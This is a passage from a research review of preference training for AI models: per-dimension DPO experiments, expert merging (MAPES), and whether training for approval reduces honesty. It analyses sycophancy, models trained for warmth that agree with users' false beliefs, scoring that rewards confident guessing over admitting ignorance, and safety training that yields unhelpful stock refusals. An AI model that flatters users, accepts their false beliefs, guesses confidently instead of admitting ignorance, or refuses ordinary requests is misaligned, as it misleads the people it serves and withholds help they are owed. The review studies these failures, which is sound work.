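The "fluency" model was probably trained on truthfulness scores, since UltraFeedback has no fluency scores. Sun and colleagues' code supports this, because the four ratings it reads are helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Another passage in the paper lists "coherence" instead of instruction-following. That label is probably wrong too, since UltraFeedback doesn't score coherence either.

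With these labels corrected, the experiment can still show whether the choice among the four scores matters, but it shows almost nothing about style.

### How small are the differences?

The later version gives results for each benchmark. Its last row is for a model trained with weights drawn from a learned distribution:

| Scores used in training | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | Winograd | MathQA |
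|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 46.36 | 48.91 | 46.22 | 28.03 | 70.70 | 33.53 |
| Honesty | 46.48 | 49.04 | 46.25 | 27.91 | 70.33 | 33.63 |
| Instruction-following | 46.39 | 49.29 | 46.24 | 28.03 | 71.06 | 33.67 |
| "Fluency" | 46.26 | 48.84 | 46.22 | 28.15 | 70.33 | 33.37 |
| All four equally | 48.71 | 45.61 | 46.15 | 29.01 | 75.09 | 32.83 |
| Learned weights | 48.35 | 48.76 | 46.20 | 29.03 | 75.06 | 33.53 |

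TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the four single-dimension models answered 229, 228, 229 and 230 of them correctly. The standard error of a score near 28% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.28\times 0.72}{817}}\approx 0.016,$$

or about 13 questions. This figure overstates the uncertainty in a comparison, because all four models answered the same questions and probably got mostly the same ones right. But even in the best case, where two models differ on only two questions and both favor the same model, a pair of coin tosses would agree that often half the time. On Winograd, the four models are also within two questions of each other, out of 273.

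Sun and colleagues nevertheless interpret some of these gaps. They suggest that honesty-oriented weights improve TruthfulQA scores, but the honesty model had the lowest TruthfulQA score in the table. They also link Winograd scores to fluency, but the "fluency" model tied for the lowest Winograd score.

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, changing the dimension moved the TruthfulQA score by at most 0.24 points, but preference training can move it much further. Melikidze and colleagues changed which models supplied the answers for DPO and measured the effect on an 8-billion-parameter model. Its TruthfulQA score fell by 0.3 points with answers from the 15 largest models in their pool, but rose by 10.0 points with answers from the 15 smallest and by 12.9 with answers from all 30.

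### Does mixing the dimensions help?

In the later version, ordinary DPO averaged 43.69%. λ-DPO with equal weights on all dimensions scored 2.5 points higher, while each model trained on a single dimension scored between 1.8 and 2.1 points higher. Training on one set of scores therefore achieves about three quarters of λ-DPO's advantage.

In the printed code, the DPO baseline averages the targets from all four sets of scores, then pairs the best answer with the worst. A model trained on ranked lists of honesty scores alone did better than this baseline, so most of the gain probably comes from the lists and graded targets, or from other differences in training, rather than from mixing the dimensions.

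The equal mix's results are also strange. Its gradient is the average of the four single-dimension gradients, so its results should normally resemble theirs. On MMLU, the four single-dimension models are within 0.22 points of each other, but the mix is 2.2 points above the best of them. On Winograd it is 4.0 points above the best, and on ARC it is 3.2 points below the worst. Neural network training isn't linear, so a mix can end up outside the range of the single-dimension models, but it is hard to see why it would be five to ten times further from them than they are from each other.

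Another change in the setup, such as the number of training steps or the test settings, could explain this. In July, the equally weighted model scored 46.0% on MMLU and 71.4% on Winograd. Those scores resemble the later single-dimension results more than those of the later equally weighted model.

### Can a model learn the best weights?

Sun and colleagues also tried to find better weights automatically. They fitted a polynomial, $f(\lambda)$, that predicts benchmark accuracy from the four weights. They then drew many candidate weightings at random and sampled from them during training with probability

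$$p(\lambda^{(j)})=\frac{e^{\tau f(\lambda^{(j)})}}{\sum_l e^{\tau f(\lambda^{(l)})}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly training favors the weightings with high predicted accuracy. This raised the average from 46.23% to 46.82%.

Sun and colleagues fitted the polynomial's 15 coefficients to five points: the four single-dimension models and the equal mix. Because the weights add up to one, only ten coefficients are independent, but five points are still too few to determine them. Infinitely many polynomials fit the points perfectly, and their predictions differ at every other weighting, so the results depend on which polynomial the fitting software selects. The method also learns from benchmark accuracy, so those benchmarks are not an independent test of the result.

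The randomly drawn weights averaged about 0.21 for helpfulness, 0.28 for honesty, 0.30 for instruction-following and 0.21 for the fourth dimension. Because λ-DPO's loss is linear in the weights, drawing them at random has the same expected effect as fixing them at these averages, which are close to 0.25 each. Yet ARC was 3.2 points higher than with the equal mix. A shift of 0.05 in the weights probably did not cause this, since moving all the weight from one dimension to another had changed ARC by less than half a point. The higher score only brings ARC back to the level of the single-dimension models.

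Two of the figures, 29.03% on TruthfulQA and 75.06% on Winograd, also can't come from a single run, because neither corresponds to a whole number of questions out of the 817 in TruthfulQA or the 273 in Winograd. They may be averages over several runs, or errors.

### MAPES: different training pairs for each dimension

Sun and colleagues' four models all learned from the same answers and differed only in the scores. *MAPES* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gave each dimension its own training pairs, taken from the binarized version of UltraFeedback. For each pair, Kim and Lee calculated the gap between the two answers' scores on each dimension $v$, $g_v=s_v^+-s_v^-$, and assigned the pair to the dimension with the largest positive gap. If the preferred answer leads by 3 points on honesty, 2 on truthfulness and 1 on each of the other two dimensions, the pair goes to honesty.

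This gave 14,169 pairs for helpfulness, 11,393 for honesty, 6,352 for instruction-following and 5,749 for truthfulness. Kim and Lee set aside 2,000 pairs and cut each of the four sets to 5,457 pairs. They then used DPO to train an *expert* on each set. An expert is an adapter, a small group of parameters added to a base model that stays fixed. The system prompt contains the name of the dimension and a target score for it.

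Pairs that distinguish one dimension clearly from the others count for more. Each pair's loss is multiplied by

$$w=\frac{g_v}{\bar g_v}\Big(1+\max\big(g_v-\bar g_{\text{other}},\,0\big)\Big),$$

where $\bar g_v$ is the average gap for that dimension and $\bar g_{\text{other}}$ is this pair's average gap on the other three. If the average honesty gap is 2, the pair above gets a weight of $1.5\times 2.67$, or about 4. A pair with a gap of 2 on every dimension would get a weight of 1.

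This selection should make the experts more distinct than Sun and colleagues' models, but it has two weaknesses. The first is how it handles ties. When several dimensions share the largest gap, the pair goes to whichever comes first in the order helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness, instruction-following, so instruction-following never gets a tied pair. A pair with identical gaps on all four counts as a helpfulness pair, which may partly explain why the helpfulness set was the largest.

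The other weakness is that the overall winner of each pair is always the preferred response, so the honesty expert is never trained on a case in which the more honest answer lost overall. If the short election reply had a lower average score than the long one, MAPES would either discard the pair or use the short reply as the loser for another dimension. The experts therefore learn to emphasize different qualities without learning what to do when honesty and overall quality conflict.

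Kim and Lee measured how similar the four training signals were. They used 128 pairs per dimension to calculate the direction in which each signal would first move the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B, then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged 0.51 and ranged from 0.39 between helpfulness and instruction-following to 0.61 between helpfulness and honesty.

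All six similarities were positive, so a small enough step toward any one dimension would also improve the fit to the other three. They were positive even though the pairs were chosen for their differences, which makes Sun and colleagues' similar results less surprising. On about 71% of the parameters measured, the four dimensions did not all push in the same direction, which is less than the 87.5% expected if the signs were random.

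### Do the experts specialize?

Kim and Lee report that each expert clearly outperformed ordinary DPO on its own dimension. But they tested each expert only on the benchmark for that dimension, so the results don't show that the experts specialized. That would require showing, for example, that the honesty expert does better on honesty than the helpfulness expert does. The experts' outputs did grow further apart during training, but four experts trained on random quarters of the data might also diverge.

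A test of blended experts gives a better indication. Kim and Lee averaged the four adapters without further training, giving one expert a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. In the table, HHH is a small set of answer pairs that tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the more honest or more helpful answer:

| Expert with double weight | IFEval | HHH honesty | HHH helpfulness | TruthfulQA |
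|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 32.2% | 65.6% | 57.6% | 40.0% |
| Honesty | 32.4% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 47.1% |
| Truthfulness | 32.0% | 65.6% | 61.0% | 47.6% |
| Instruction-following | 32.9% | 63.9% | 57.6% | 42.8% |
| None (equal weights) | 34.9% | 67.2% | 59.3% | 45.0% |

The choice of expert clearly mattered on TruthfulQA, where emphasizing truthfulness instead of helpfulness gained 7.6 points, or about 62 questions. Honesty behaved like truthfulness, while helpfulness behaved more like instruction-following. Sun and colleagues proposed a different division, which groups helpfulness with honesty.

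The other columns show little specialization. The instruction-following blend had the best IFEval score of the four unequal blends, but by less than a point, and the equally weighted blend scored higher. The helpfulness blend tied for the lowest score on helpfulness. The HHH subsets have only 61 pairs for honesty and 59 for helpfulness, so the scores differ by at most one or two pairs for honesty and four for helpfulness among the unequal blends.

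Even the TruthfulQA result may be flawed, because Kim and Lee found 576 of the test's 817 questions word for word in their training pool. Questions that invite false answers probably went mostly to the honesty and truthfulness experts, which would have given those two more training on the test questions. The finished MAPES model scored slightly higher on the 241 unseen questions than on the full set (44.8% against 43.3%), so the overlap doesn't seem to have inflated its overall score. There is no such breakdown for the blends. The overlap also weakens TruthfulQA as a test of Sun and colleagues' models, which were also trained on UltraFeedback.

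### Putting the experts back together

The rest of MAPES combines the four experts into one model. It keeps the largest 20% of each expert's parameter changes and sets the others to zero. For each parameter, it adds up the remaining changes to determine whether the merged value should rise or fall, and drops changes in the opposite direction. It then averages the changes that are left, giving up to twice as much weight to an expert's change if it matches the direction in which that expert's own preference pairs would push the parameter.

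Suppose the helpfulness expert raises a parameter by 0.4, the honesty expert raises it by 0.2 and the instruction-following expert lowers it by 0.1. The total is positive, so the method drops the instruction-following expert's change to this parameter. If the weights for helpfulness and honesty are 1.5 and 2, the merged change is $(1.5\times 0.4+2\times 0.2)/3.5$, or about 0.29.

Merging damages the model at first, so Kim and Lee train the result for one more pass through the data. They use DPO with a penalty for departing from the experts' averaged predictions. The whole procedure takes 15% to 19% more GPU time than DPO. The table shows the average over five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B:

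| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.2 |
| Ordinary DPO | 42.3 |
| Plain average of the four experts, no further training | 46.4 |
| MAPES merge, no further training | 35.7 |
| MAPES merge, then DPO without the penalty | 46.4 |
| MAPES with random assignment of pairs | 45.3 |
| MAPES with one expert trained on all the pairs | 46.0 |
| Full MAPES | 49.0 |

MAPES had the highest average on all four base models that Kim and Lee tried. The single expert, which learned from the same pairs, is the most useful comparison for judging the effect of separate dimensions. Keeping the experts separate added 3.0 points. The gain came from helpfulness and instruction-following, while honesty was 72.1% either way.

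Random assignment supports a similar conclusion. It lowered the overall score by 3.8 points, but TruthfulQA fell by only 0.3 points and HHH honesty by the equivalent of two questions. The largest drop, 9.5 points, was on Arena-Hard, which doesn't target honesty or truthfulness. If sorting the pairs had isolated those two qualities, scores on TruthfulQA and HHH honesty should have fallen most.

The lead over ordinary DPO is harder to interpret. Kim and Lee chose learning rates by validation loss, which gave DPO one fifth of the experts' rate on three of the four base models. Ordinary DPO may simply have changed those models less. The gains on Qwen2.5-7B also came mostly from tests that compare the probabilities of ready-made answers. HHH honesty rose from 49.2% to 72.1%, while IFEval, where the model writes its own answers, rose from 39.7% to 39.9%.

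Training on the four dimensions also affected harmlessness, which Kim and Lee had left out. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 32.8% to 72.4% on HHH's harmlessness pairs, but gained only 2.5 points on a larger harmlessness test. Kim and Lee point out that harmlessness is correlated with the other scores in UltraFeedback, so the improvement doesn't require any special kind of transfer. An improvement on one dimension is therefore poor evidence that training targeted that dimension.

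### When one dimension makes a large difference

Training on a single dimension can produce very different models when the dimensions conflict and the tests measure them directly. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, trained a Llama 3 model with DPO on safety alone and on helpfulness alone. They measured how often its answers were harmless and how often a judge preferred them for helpfulness:

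| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |

Each of the two models improved on the dimension it was trained on, helpfulness or harmlessness, and got worse on the other. After training, they differed by 60 points on harmlessness and 32 on helpfulness. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety training rewards stock refusals, which are harmless but don't help the user. When they sampled answers to safety prompts, more than 30% received the lowest possible helpfulness score.

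The prompts changed along with the dimension. The safety prompts came from SafeRLHF, a dataset that includes many dangerous requests, and the helpfulness prompts came from HelpSteer2. A model trained only on dangerous requests may learn to refuse too often, regardless of how its responses are scored. To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the dimension, researchers would have to train on both sets of scores for the same prompts.

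Huang and colleagues blame the prompts for much of the conflict. A plain request for something dangerous is hard to answer both safely and usefully, and sampling 64 answers instead of 16 didn't raise the best helpfulness scores. They had a language model rewrite such prompts to include a second, legitimate aim. Their method then looks for answers that do well on one dimension while meeting a minimum standard on the others. It raised the average score by 4.6% when they trained on several dimensions at once.

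### How much depends on the training method?

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, kept the data fixed and changed the method. They used DPO, KTO, PPO and ORPO to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on general and safety preferences together. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that needs a reward model, and ORPO adds a preference loss to ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

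A larger Llama model then compared the answers with reference answers, one criterion at a time. These are the scores on prompts similar to those in training:

| Method | Factuality | Safety | Conciseness | Proactivity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.0 | 86.0 | 61.2 | 53.9 | 46.9 |
| PPO | 77.6 | 95.9 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 48.0 |
| DPO | 76.5 | 96.6 | 43.1 | 94.0 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 77.6 | 93.4 | 61.9 | 72.8 | 48.5 |
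| KTO | 79.7 | 98.0 | 40.1 | 86.3 | 45.9 |

Proactivity means offering a safe alternative when refusing a harmful request, and diversity measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ. The four methods are within about 3 points of each other on factuality but 22 points apart on conciseness. DPO's long answers scored badly on conciseness. They scored well on proactivity because a longer refusal has room to suggest an alternative.

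The methods differed more on unfamiliar prompts. On one such set, factuality was 66.9 for KTO, 66.2 for DPO, 62.1 for ORPO and 58.9 for PPO. On a set of new harmful prompts, DPO scored 91.7 for safety and ORPO scored 71.2.

Conciseness is also the least reliable score. The judge agreed with people on 98.4% of safety judgements and 77.6% of factuality judgements, but only 63.2% for conciseness, where guessing between two outcomes would give about 50%. The paper also has conflicting conciseness scores for PPO at a lower sampling temperature. One table lists 64.2, while the error rates in another imply 30.6. Those error rates may describe an older PPO model that tended to write long answers. Until that is clear, the finding that PPO best combines conciseness with proactivity is uncertain.

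These results show that the training method by itself can change an answer's style far more than its accuracy. An experiment that trained for honesty with DPO and for brevity with PPO therefore couldn't separate the effect of the dimension from that of the method. The results don't show what happens when a model is trained on factuality or conciseness alone, because all four methods learned from the same combined preferences.

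### What would a decisive experiment need?

Researchers would need separate content and style scores for the same answers. HelpSteer2 already scores correctness and verbosity separately. Researchers could also add scores for length, formatting and tone to UltraFeedback or to the Tülu 3 preference data. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), the Tülu 3 data contain 270,000 pairs with answers from 24 models. That should leave enough pairs even after strict selection.

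Each model should be trained with the same prompts, method and number of pairs, and with similar gaps between preferred and rejected responses. In many of the pairs, content and style should favor different responses, so that the models don't receive nearly the same labels. A model trained on shuffled labels would show how much of any change comes from the training itself rather than the dimension.

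The released UltraFeedback data include the principle used in the system prompt for each answer. Researchers could use this to check whether a model trained on honesty scores learns to judge its own knowledge or only to repeat the hedging phrases that some of those prompts recommended.

Each model should then be scored on correctness, verbosity, formatting and tone, whichever of these it was trained on. If training on a dimension has an effect specific to that dimension, each model will improve most on the one it was trained on. The tests should score answers the models write to prompts that don't appear in the training data. Programs can measure length and formatting, and people or a judge model that didn't supply the training labels can assess the rest.

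The experiment also needs enough questions and training runs. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of questions. Researchers would then need about 7,800 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one percentage point in accuracy. With TruthfulQA's 817 questions, they could reliably detect only differences of about 3 points or more. They would also need several training runs per dimension, since two runs with almost the same weights can apparently differ by 3 points on ARC.

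Finally, researchers need to define "comparable" before they see the results. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two models are equal, especially when the test is small. If researchers count any difference under one point as comparable, they can claim that two models are comparable only when the whole margin of error around the measured difference is within one point in either direction.

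## Does training for approval make a model less honest?

Most people want correct information, so they usually prefer an honest answer. But when a user believes something false or the model doesn't know the answer, a rater who can't check the facts may choose the reply that agrees with the user or sounds most confident. Training then makes the model more likely to give such replies.

Even a slight preference for agreement in the reward model can make a language model much more likely to accept users' false beliefs. Suppose the reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and 1.2 points for agreeing with the user (the numbers are invented). When the user is right, a correct answer also agrees with the user and gets both rewards, so training makes the model more accurate. When the user is wrong, correcting the mistake gets 1 point and agreeing with it gets 1.2. Under the first section's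 formula for the best policy, with $\beta=0.1$, this gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. A model that used to accept 10% of false beliefs would now accept 45%, but a test in which users state no opinions would not show this change.

### Do raters reward agreement?

Researchers call unwarranted agreement or praise *sycophancy*. The early evidence comes from a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues of Claude 1.3, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, all long since replaced. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, a review by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that Sharma and colleagues found that replies matching a user's stated view often got higher preference ratings, and that optimizing for those ratings could make a model less truthful.

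The review also covers a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who tested 11 models and ran three experiments with 2,405 people. The models approved of users' actions 49% more often than human advisers. Participants who received approving advice about a conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. They still preferred the approving assistants and trusted them more. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward advice that made people less willing to repair conflicts.

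Sycophancy is hard to measure with a single number. A model that changes its answer when a user objects may be giving in, or the user may have been right. SycEval, one of the tests Wu and colleagues describe, therefore counts changes toward the truth separately from changes toward falsehood. Another of these tests, which uses medical conversations with increasingly insistent users, ranks models differently from SycEval.

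### Training five models to sound warmer

These studies show what people reward, but not how a pleasing style affects a model's accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested that directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took chatbot replies from real conversations, rewrote each one to sound warmer while aiming to keep its content, and fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. The training set was small, with 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies, according to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025).

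All five models then made more mistakes. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so these are large increases. The damage also depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
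|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees. Warm models could also become evasive when the user had stated no belief. The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study gives the example of a question about whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might reply that coughing is "an interesting response".

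The paper's abstract reports a much larger increase of 10 to 30 points. That range doesn't match the averages for plain questions and may describe individual models in the hardest conditions.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as before on MMLU and school math, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter (734 characters against 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 points to 7.0. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower.

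Asking a model to be warm can also increase its errors without any fine-tuning. In the preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues gave two of the original models a system prompt asking for warmth. The effect was weaker and less consistent than with fine-tuning, but when users stated false beliefs, errors rose by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the warm style made the models less accurate. The style included empathy, informal language and phrases that validate the user, and validating someone is close to agreeing with them. A model might learn to be friendly without losing accuracy if its training replies were kind in tone but firm about mistakes. The models also learned by imitating rewritten replies rather than from ratings. So the study shows that a style people often like can make a model less accurate, but it doesn't show how much of that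 style ordinary preference training would produce.

The warm models' results weaken the case for treating content and style training as comparable. Their MMLU scores barely changed while their written answers got worse. Sun and colleagues relied mostly on multiple-choice tests, so they could have missed a similar change in their models. The length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested lowered accuracy only on open-ended questions.

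### Why guessing pays

A model can also give wrong answers because the scoring rewards a guess. Suppose a correct answer earns $R$ points, a wrong one $W$ and "I don't know" $D$. A model whose best answer has probability $p$ of being right does better by guessing when

$$pR+(1-p)W>D,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{D-W}{R-W}.$$

| Scoring | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Guessing pays above |
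|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| One point off for a wrong answer | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Three points off for a wrong answer | 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| Melikidze and colleagues' honesty scale | 5 | 1 | 3 | 50% |

When only correct answers earn credit, a model does better by guessing than by saying "I don't know", even if the guess has only a 1% chance of being right. The incentive to guess is even stronger when a rater can't tell a confident mistake from a correct answer, because both earn the same approval and "I don't know" earns less.

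The last row uses the honesty scale described earlier. Oddly, hedging never has the highest expected score on that scale. A correct but unsure answer gets 4, and an unsure answer that is entirely wrong gets 2. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, it can expect 3.8 points for a confident answer, 3.4 for a hedged one and 3 for declining. At 30%, the figures are 2.2, 2.6 and 3. For a question with one short answer, a model trained to maximize this score should therefore either answer with full confidence or decline.

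Developers can reward a model for reporting its uncertainty accurately if it states its confidence as a number, $q$. A standard penalty is $(1-q)^2$ when the answer is right and $q^2$ when it is wrong. The expected penalty is smallest when $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is right. A model with a 30% chance of being right would expect a penalty of 0.57 if it claimed 90% confidence and 0.21 if it claimed 30%. This rule removes the benefit of overstating confidence, though it doesn't make the answers better.

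### Teaching a model to decline

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, made an early attempt to train a model to admit ignorance. To find out what the model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, didn't know, they first had it answer each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions ten times and compared its answers with the reference answers.

The simplest version counted a question as known if at least one of the model's ten answers was correct. The model then learned to give one of its own correct answers to a known question and a standard apology to an unknown one. A second version added a confidence statement to the answers to known questions, based on how often the model had been right. A third used all ten attempts and replaced only the wrong ones with apologies, so a question the model got right seven times appeared with seven correct answers and three apologies.

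The table shows results on other TriviaQA questions. "Wrong answers declined" is how often the model admitted it didn't know, out of the questions it still couldn't answer. "Right answers lost" is the share of questions it had previously answered correctly but now declined.

| Version | Wrong answers declined | Right answers lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
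| Instruction in the prompt only | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Known or unknown | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| With confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| All ten attempts | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

For every 100 questions, the original model got about 74 right and 26 wrong. The last version declined to answer about 12 of the 74 and at most 18 of the 26. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Accuracy fell by only 5 points, partly because a reply that apologized but still gave the right answer counted as correct.

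The trained models also declined questions on new subjects. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which were too recent for the model to have learned about. The original model declined none of them, while the versions trained with confidence statements or all ten attempts declined between 80% and 87%. But on another set of general questions, the version trained on all ten attempts declined 24% of those it had previously answered correctly.

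Yang and colleagues also trained a model on the reference answers alone, including those to the quarter of questions it could hardly have known how to answer. On 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered perfectly, this model's accuracy fell to 87.7%, while the versions trained to admit ignorance stayed at about 96%. The researchers suspect that forcing a model to answer beyond its knowledge teaches it to make things up, even when the answers it is trained on are true.

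Helpfulness barely fell. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4 rated the original model 8.62, the version that expresses its confidence in words 8.61 and the version trained on all ten attempts 8.56. A second judge model found similarly small differences. But the requests in this test were for things like summaries and creative writing, which rarely require a model to admit ignorance. Helpfulness suffered more on factual questions, some of which the trained model declined unnecessarily.

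### How often do current models guess?

The testing company Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge on more than 40 topics, in November 2025. At the time, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports accuracy and also a *hallucination rate*:

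$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}.$$

This rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it can't give the correct answer. In late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was third at 8%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

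The test also has a net score, which adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and doesn't penalize declining. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The gap implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it doesn't answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate must be around 57%. It leads because it answers so many questions correctly, even though it gives a wrong answer instead of declining on more than half of the rest.

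OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the next-highest accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). So the two most knowledgeable models come from different companies than the two most cautious ones. A ranking by accuracy alone would give developers no reason to reduce guessing. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis set accuracy on this test at 10% of its overall index and avoiding hallucinations at 5%.

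A model can guess less without giving fewer correct answers. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that, on the older version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was slightly more accurate. The models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this comparison what training caused the drop.

### Honesty or the wording of honesty?

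Because an honesty judge sees only the text, a model might learn to produce words such as "probably" without getting any better at recognizing its own ignorance. The randomly drawn principles in UltraFeedback's system prompts make it possible to test part of this. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* compares the phrasing of answers written under different principles, adjusting for the model, the source of the prompt and the length of the answer. The figures are odds ratios, so 1 means that a phrase is as common as it is under the helpfulness principle:

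| Phrase | Honesty | Truthfulness | Stating a confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not X but Y" | 1.34 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| "rather than" | 1.15 | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| "instead of" | 1.13 | 1.07 | 0.79 |
| "not only … but" | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

Instructing models to be honest made them use more corrections and disclaimers and less emphasis. The effect on any one phrase was modest. If 10% of answers contained "rather than" under the helpfulness principle, about 11% would contain it under the honesty principle. The principles were assigned at random, so the instruction must have caused the difference. The more specific request to state a confidence level didn't make corrective phrases more common.

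The study didn't measure whether the answers also became more accurate, so we can't tell whether only the wording changed. It also tested instructions given to models from 2023, and training on honesty scores might have a different effect. Training on the overall labels in UltraFeedback wouldn't obviously teach this phrasing, since GPT-4's preferred answers were slightly less likely to contain "not X but Y" or "instead of", and more likely to contain "not only … but".

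Reward models seem to give higher scores to sentences with "rather than" clauses. The researchers took 424 sentences from research papers and replaced each "rather than" clause with another clause of the same length. All four Skywork reward models they tested tended to score the original higher. The researchers suggest that disclaiming a stronger claim looks careful in a single answer, and that raters who see one answer at a time can't notice when it becomes a habit. Their test of Tülu 3, whose preference data include honesty scores, doesn't support this, because the model used "rather than" no more often after preference training than before.

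UltraFeedback's honesty scores may also fail to teach a model about its own limits because the scored answers came from 17 other models. An admission of ignorance that was honest from Pythia-12B could be false from a stronger model that can answer the question. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by basing every label on what the model being trained had answered correctly.

### When do honesty and approval conflict?

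Training for a reward model's approval doesn't always make a model less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues' model stayed as accurate as before when trained without the length penalty. Yang and colleagues' honesty training hardly affected helpfulness. The warm models, however, got worse on every factual test.

One difference between the studies is how they chose the training answers. Yang and colleagues used reference answers to decide when the model should answer and when it should apologize, so a confident mistake never counted as a good reply. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote replies for tone, and nothing in the training rewarded a model for correcting a user. Training on ratings from people who don't check facts also lacks that reward.

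The results depend just as much on which requests are used to test the model. A model asked to write a story or a summary can be both honest and helpful, so on such requests honesty training won't appear to reduce helpfulness. The two conflict when the user is sad, is mistaken or wants an answer the model doesn't have. If Ibrahim and colleagues had used only plain questions, they would have missed the largest increases in errors, and if they had used only MMLU, they would have found almost no increase.
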